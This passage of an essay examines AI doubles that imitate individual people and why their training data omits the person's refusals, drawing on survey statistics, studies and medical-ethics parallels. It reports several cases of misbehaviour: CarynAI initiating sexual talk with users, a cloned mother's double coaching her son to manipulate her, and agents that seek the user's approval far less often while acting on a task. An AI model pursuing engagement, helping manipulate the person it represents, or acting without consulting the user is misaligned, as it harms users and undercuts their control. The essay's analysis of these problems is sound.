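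CarynAI's role as a paid companion also pushed it toward continuing where a person would decline. *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that Marjorie herself called the bot a "virtual girlfriend". A company that charges by the minute loses money when its product ends a conversation, although nothing in these reports shows that the developers trained CarynAI to prolong conversations. The girlfriend role alone may have been enough to produce this behavior. In under ten minutes, the bot told Fortune's reporter that it loved her and wanted to undress her.

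Finally, many users pressed for sexual conversation. Their pressure can't fully explain the bot's behavior, because the bot sometimes began such conversations. The romantic role can't either, if the friendlier version really behaved as Marjorie described. But that version still faced aggressive users, and its developers may have used a similar model, so comparing the two companies' versions doesn't isolate the cause.

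The developers had also deliberately set aside some of Marjorie's limits. She would presumably not have agreed to be the girlfriend of thousands of strangers herself, so a perfect imitation of her would have turned down the job. The developers needed a double that lacked this limit but kept the others, and they could not have worked out which limits to keep from any record of her own behaviour.

### Requests that only a double receives

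Sarah Baldeo's double coached her 15-year-old son on persuading her to let him visit a coffee shop. The double was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that its maker sets up with instructions and documents. Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026) reports that her son used its advice on how to frame his request. Landymore quotes Baldeo's first reaction: "I was manipulated by my own reasoning". On reflection she called it "a really clever way to use it", so it isn't clear that she would have wanted the double to refuse.

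If the double did cross one of the mother's limits, it did so by helping someone manipulate her. Her private text messages with her son may well have included refusals, but probably not of this kind, because a teenager rarely asks his mother how to manipulate her. People ask a double for some things they would never ask the original, so even a complete record of the original's answers would contain little evidence of how the original would respond to those requests.

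*AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes another family, in which a boy named Jayce told a double of his father that he wanted to cheat on an assignment. The double answered that he was a "smart cookie" who didn't need to cheat. The father might have given the same sensible deflection, but so might most parents and most chatbots. The answer therefore doesn't show that the double had learned anything about this father's limits.

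### Sorting the evidence by cause

None of this evidence tests whether an imitator becomes too willing because refusals are missing from the public record. The simulated customers and chatbot users weren't based on public records, and the Columbia twins were based on survey answers. CarynAI may have learned from public videos, but that is disputed. The argument that missing refusals are a cause still rests on the numbers in Ana's record and on what imitation training rewards.

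Assistant training could explain why Chen's simulated parents were eager and the simulated airline customers were polite. It could also explain the earlier finding that models playing characters drift back towards their ordinary answers in long conversations. But none of these studies compared the same model before and after that training, which would have isolated its effect. The models in Huang's study differed from one another, which suggests that any such effect varies a good deal between models.

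A lack of information about the individual is a better-supported explanation. It would explain why permission to disengage corrected the average but left the wrong customers resisting. The Columbia twins had plenty of information and still gave fairly typical answers, so models may also make poor use of the information they have. More data about Ana would help with missing information but might do little if the model uses it poorly.

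The double's role matters most in the two anecdotes. Whatever material the builder used, a paid girlfriend and a family adviser both have reasons to go along with a request, and the original person would not have those reasons.

An experiment could separate the first cause from the rest, using a volunteer like Ana who kept all 1,000 requests and her answers. The researchers would train one imitator on the 188 answers that became public, including 8 refusals, and another on 188 answers drawn at random, including about 75 refusals. Both imitators would use the same model and instructions, and would answer several hundred new requests that the volunteer had also answered privately. If the second imitator's refusals matched hers much better, the difference would be due to which answers became public. Mistakes that both imitators made would need another explanation.

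## What other data would reveal a person's limits

An experimenter would need all 1,000 of Ana's requests, but a builder who wants to correct her double needs less. Ana knows most of what her posts leave out, including the requests she received, how she answered them and why. A builder can get this from her in several ways, each with drawbacks and gaps.

### Asking about a random sample

Suppose Ana's assistant picks 50 of the 812 untraced requests at random, and Ana looks up how she answered each one. She refused 392 of the 812 (48%), so the sample should contain about 24 refusals. Scaling 24 out of 50 up to 812 gives about 390 refusals, and adding the 8 public ones gives 398 out of 1,000, or 40%. The standard error is just under 6 percentage points, so most samples would give an estimate between 29% and 51%. From her posts alone, the rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 82%. A sample of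 200 requests would cut the standard error to about 2.5 points.

Statisticians call this double sampling. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, traces it to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who proposed in 1946 that survey researchers pursue only a sample of the people who had not replied. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two American states that about 53,000 people answered, with response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and heard back from over 90%. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) recommends double sampling for medical records when the missing values may be MNAR. Unlike a shadow variable, it requires no assumption about why the answers are missing.

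It requires a list to draw from, which only someone with access to Ana's inbox has. The second round can also have gaps. If 10 of the 24 refusals involve confidential projects and Ana skips them, the builder sees 14 refusals among 40 answers and estimates her refusal rate at 29%. A small sample also tends to miss rare requests. If five of the 812 came from tobacco companies, there is a 73% chance that none of them is among the 50. The assistant could sort the requests by industry and sample from each, but that wouldn't help with companies that never wrote.

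Letting Ana choose the 50 herself would be easier, but she would probably choose the ones she remembers or likes to talk about. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) shows how much such choices can matter. It compared the ratings that listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service had chosen to give with their ratings of ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. About 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. They were consistent when they rated the same song twice, so the difference came mainly from which songs they had rated.

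Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings to estimate that listeners had a 22.5% chance of rating a song they would give five stars, and a 1.4% chance of rating a song they would give one. The ratio, about 16, happens to be close to the 15 assumed for Ana. It reflects both which songs listeners heard and which of those they chose to rate, since they could steer the station towards music they liked.

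The researchers trained one model that did not account for this selection and another that used the estimated rates. On the random songs, the first model was off by an average of 1.21 stars and the second by 0.71. The rates came from only 400 listeners, none of whom were in the test. When the second model had to learn the rates mostly from the chosen ratings, it did much worse and treated almost all the missing ratings as two stars.

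Ana's 50 answers would give a builder her trace rates in the same way. Eight public refusals out of an estimated 398 is 2%, and 180 public acceptances out of 602 is 30%, so the builder would know to give each public refusal 15 times the weight of a public acceptance in training. This corrects how often the double refuses, but may do little to improve which requests it refuses. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about twins of survey participants. Answers from real people can correct a twin's average error, but they can't supply information about individuals that its predictions lack.

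### Interviews and questionnaires

An interview can bring out a person's reasons and cover requests that nobody has made yet. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of imitators built from interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave each person's material to a language model, had it answer as that person, and compared its answers with the real ones. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

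| What the model had about the person | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The middle column shows how often the model picked the same option as the person on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Always choosing the most common answer would match 59.3% of answers. The last row matters because people don't always repeat their own answers. An earlier version of the study divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities*. This ratio is probably the source of Scientific American's statement that the agents' answers were 85% identical to people's.

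These imitators captured more of the individual than the Columbia twins did, which resembled the underlying model more than the person. When given both the interview and the survey answers, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a version given no personal information 64% of the time.

But Park and colleagues did not test whether the imitators refused what the person would refuse. They measured attitudes, personality traits, choices in the games and reactions in five psychology experiments. The games come closest to testing refusal, because a player can decline to share money or cooperate. The interviews did not help predict those choices, and no version did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that an interview may capture the values people express without capturing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Ana faces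 that kind of decision when a company she dislikes makes her a well-paid offer.

A life-story interview may also never cover a person's limits. In this study, the interview contained a direct answer to only about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. A builder who wants to know Ana's limits would do better to ask what she last turned down, what would have changed her answer, and whether she regrets anything she accepted. Asking takes time and perhaps money, as participants in this study received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games.

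### What people say they would decline

Ana might answer such questions sincerely and still be wrong. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked one group of people to hand over their unlocked phones so that an experimenter could read their web search histories. They asked another group whether they would agree to this. In the second group, 27% said yes, but 92% of the first group handed over their phones. If the groups were alike, most of the people who predicted they would refuse would have complied.

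Many of those who comply would rather not. In *Giving people the words to say no*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) attribute this to the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face, which can seem to imply something bad about the person asking. The researchers told some participants they could refuse to hand over their phones, and gave others a phrase to use, such as "I'd rather not". Those who got the phrase felt freer to refuse, but it made no statistically significant difference to compliance, which was between 70% and 83% in every group of the two main experiments.

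The same gap appears when people have to object to something. *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* reports an experiment in which 66% of participants said they would confront prejudice, but only 24% of those who actually encountered it did. People with a stronger personal motivation to avoid prejudice were more likely to say they would speak up, but not significantly more likely to do it. An imitator that works from a person's stated values may therefore overestimate how often they would object.

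A builder therefore has to decide whether to train Ana's double on her predictions of how she would respond or on her actual behaviour. A double trained on her predictions would refuse some requests that she, and a double trained on her behaviour, would give in to. Her predictions may be the better guide for a double meant to protect her, because they reflect what she wants when nobody is waiting for an answer. The gap between predictions and behaviour may be smaller for a consultant like Ana than in these experiments, since she gets most requests by email, where refusing is easier.

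### Private correspondence

Ana's inbox would show how she responded to requests that readers of her posts can't see. It contains the requests, with the sender, fee and date, alongside her replies, so it shows which ones she ignored as well as which she declined. It also contains second and third attempts to persuade her, from which a model could learn when she gives way.

It still leaves out phone calls and requests that people never sent, and the reasons in it may be polite but untrue. If Ana objected to gambling but told a gambling company that she was fully booked, a model could learn that she would work for one when she had time.

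The greater difficulty is that other people wrote about half of the correspondence. A client may have told Ana about a merger, or a friend may have told her about an illness, on the understanding that only she would read it. A double that retrieves old messages could repeat what they wrote to a stranger. Fine-tuning makes exact repetition less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a builder can't easily remove one message from a trained model.

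Ana could take out the sensitive threads first, as Wellyanto did, but this brings back the selection problem. Suppose she removes 100 of her refusals and 20 of her acceptances because they mention confidential matters. Refusals then make up 300 of the remaining 880 answers, or 34%. It would be safer to keep every request but reduce it to a line in a table, such as "drug company, paid report, declined". This preserves the refusal rate and much of the selection, but loses details she may have based her answer on. A person or program also has to read the messages to make the table.

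### Written rules

A rule states Ana's decision about cases that haven't come up, which even a complete archive lacks. If she writes "Decline all work for tobacco companies", her double needs no examples. Current models follow such rules well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or to ask the user first. They chose correctly in 97% to 100% of cases, and their few mistakes with ordinary written policies were all unnecessary questions. In the main study, which had no such policy, ten models agreed with the majority of three human judges only 51% to 73% of the time. The judges often disagreed with each other, so part of the shortfall comes from cases without a clear answer.

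Rules are limited because people write few of them and can't foresee every case. Medicine has long had this problem with advance directives, in which people state the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation the patient ends up in.

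A program could look for the gaps and ask about them. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) proposes a tool called PrefList, which chooses extra questions for each patient. In one example, it asks a man whether his wishes would change if he had a terminal illness and a year to live, and then whether they would change if he had only a month. A similar tool could ask Ana whether her rule on tobacco also covers vaping, or a hospital that takes tobacco money.

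Such questions are especially efficient for finding thresholds. For example, Ana's travel limit for unpaid talks is somewhere between one and four hours. Asking her about two and a half hours halves that range, and four questions, each at the midpoint of what remains, narrow it to about 11 minutes. Her posts might not narrow it that far in ten years. But her answers are predictions about herself, and they will go out of date as her life changes.

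### Passing the request to Ana

When a double has no good evidence about a kind of request, it can ask the person instead of guessing. Even people who know someone well are not very good at guessing what they would want. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* cites a review of 16 studies in which patients' chosen representatives, often relatives, predicted which treatments the patients would want. They were right 68% of the time overall, and 58% of the time in scenarios involving dementia. Single conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve their guesses. All the studies used hypothetical cases because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated.

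For patients who can't answer for themselves, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique, notes that this data could include social media posts. Whether or not guessing is justified for these patients, Ana's double can ask her directly because she is able to answer.

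The simplest policy is for the double to pass to Ana any kind of request that her posts don't cover. This works for tobacco, which her posts never mention. It fails for unpaid talks, because her posts mention many talks she accepted and hardly any she declined. The double would seem to have enough evidence, so it would accept without asking her.

Models may also ask the user too rarely. The Scientific American writer asked his agent for a secret that nobody else knew. A person might well have declined, but the agent replied that it loved astronomy. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 situations in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action needed the user's approval or more information. In the other, it carried out the task itself and could stop to ask. Every model asked less often when it was acting, with the largest drop from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two forms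 differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the drop. Since models follow explicit rules well, an instruction such as "Never accept paid work without asking me" should be more reliable than leaving the decision to the model's judgement.

Every question takes some of Ana's attention, so a double that asked about all 1,000 requests would save her little. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can search past records before they interrupt someone. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose Ana's archive has a 50% chance of containing a comparable request, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17%, and after two to 8%, so it soon becomes better to ask Ana than to search again. Meanwhile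 the double has to tell the sender something, and many people would take "I'll check with Ana" as a polite no.

Ana's replies to these questions are new evidence, and they can include refusals she would be reluctant to make public. But they cover only the requests the double was unsure about. If it wrongly turns down every school without asking her, she may never find out. She should therefore also review a small random sample of its confident decisions, which is another use of double sampling.

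### What each mistake costs

How often a double should ask depends on how bad its mistakes are. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out a rule for this in 1970. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and passing a case on is a fraction c as bad, a system should answer only when it is more than 1 − c sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

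The double's two possible mistakes, wrongly accepting a request and wrongly declining one, are unlikely to cost Ana the same. Suppose wrongly accepting costs her £1,000 in time and embarrassment, wrongly declining costs £200, and answering a question from her double costs £100. Let p be the probability that she would decline. The expected cost is £1,000 × p for accepting and £200 × (1 − p) for declining, compared with £100 for asking. The double should therefore accept if p is below 10%, decline if p is above 50%, and ask her if p is in between.

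*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. Here the estimate of p would be badly wrong. Many of Ana's refusals are missing from her posts, so a double that learned from the posts would put p at 4.3%, conclude that accepting costs £43 on average, and never ask. At her true rate of 40%, accepting costs £400 on average, four times as much as asking.

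The harm from a mistake varies from one request to another. Ana can usually cancel a talk, but she can't take back a confidential document once she has shared it. A wrongly declined invitation may go to someone else for good. One mistake can also lead to more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model of how much of an agent's work a person should review. If the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the burden of reviewing it, the person should check about a fifth of the actions. If it is 80%, they should check over nine-tenths. These figures depend on assumptions made up for illustration.

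Some builders would avoid the calculation by making the double cautious. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes "twin agents" that represent an absent colleague's views but never commit to anything on that person's behalf. This prevents many cases where the twin would accept something the person would have refused, but it can still disclose something the person would have kept private.

A cautious default can be sensible without matching Ana's boundary. Suppose her double can't reach her and has to accept or decline. With the costs above, it should decline whenever p is more than one in six, so it would turn down a request that she would accept four times out of five. If it declined all 1,000 requests, its mistakes would cost £120,000, compared with £400,000 if it accepted them all. But it would agree with her only 40% of the time by declining them all, compared with 60% by accepting them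 all. The default would also change if the costs changed, even if Ana's boundary stayed the same.

Medical ethics makes a similar distinction between "substituted judgment", where a representative chooses what the patient would have chosen, and "best interests", where they choose what is best for the patient's well-being. A cautious default is a best-interests decision, but other people may mistake it for substituted judgment. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that people may read a twin's decisions as the person's own judgment, even when the twin had permission to act but did something the person would not endorse. If Ana's double declines a school out of caution, in her voice and under her name, the school will think that Ana said no.

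### Who can agree to a record of refusals

Ana can let a builder keep her own answers, but she can't consent for the people who wrote to her. A record of her refusals would name the conference she turned down and the friend whose business she declined to back. Interviews raise the same problem less obviously. The one Park and colleagues used invites people to talk about the arrests of relatives and friends, who are not there to object. The participants gave informed consent for academic research only, and the researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them.

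A person's agreement to share records of her refusals may also be less free than it looks. In one experiment, most people handed over their unlocked phones when the experimenter asked. An employee whose company wants to build a model that imitates her has more reason to comply than a student in a laboratory. Asking in writing and giving her time to answer would make it easier for her to say no.

The record could also help people who want to change her answers. It would show the fee at which she starts to accept, the excuses she uses when she is wavering, and how many times someone has to ask. A client who knew that she gives way at £1,500 would not offer £3,000, and one who knew that she usually agrees at the third request would keep asking until then. A list of her firm rules would help them less, because it would show what she won't do but not how to persuade her.

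Even if the record is kept secret, strangers could learn a person's limits by questioning a double trained on it. The four questions that helped Ana's tool locate her travel limit would work just as well for a conference organiser, who could ask the double in a few minutes without Ana noticing. Ana could limit how many offers one sender may try, or have the double answer only real invitations. But an organiser who needs to compare three venues will ask much the same questions as one who is looking for her limit.
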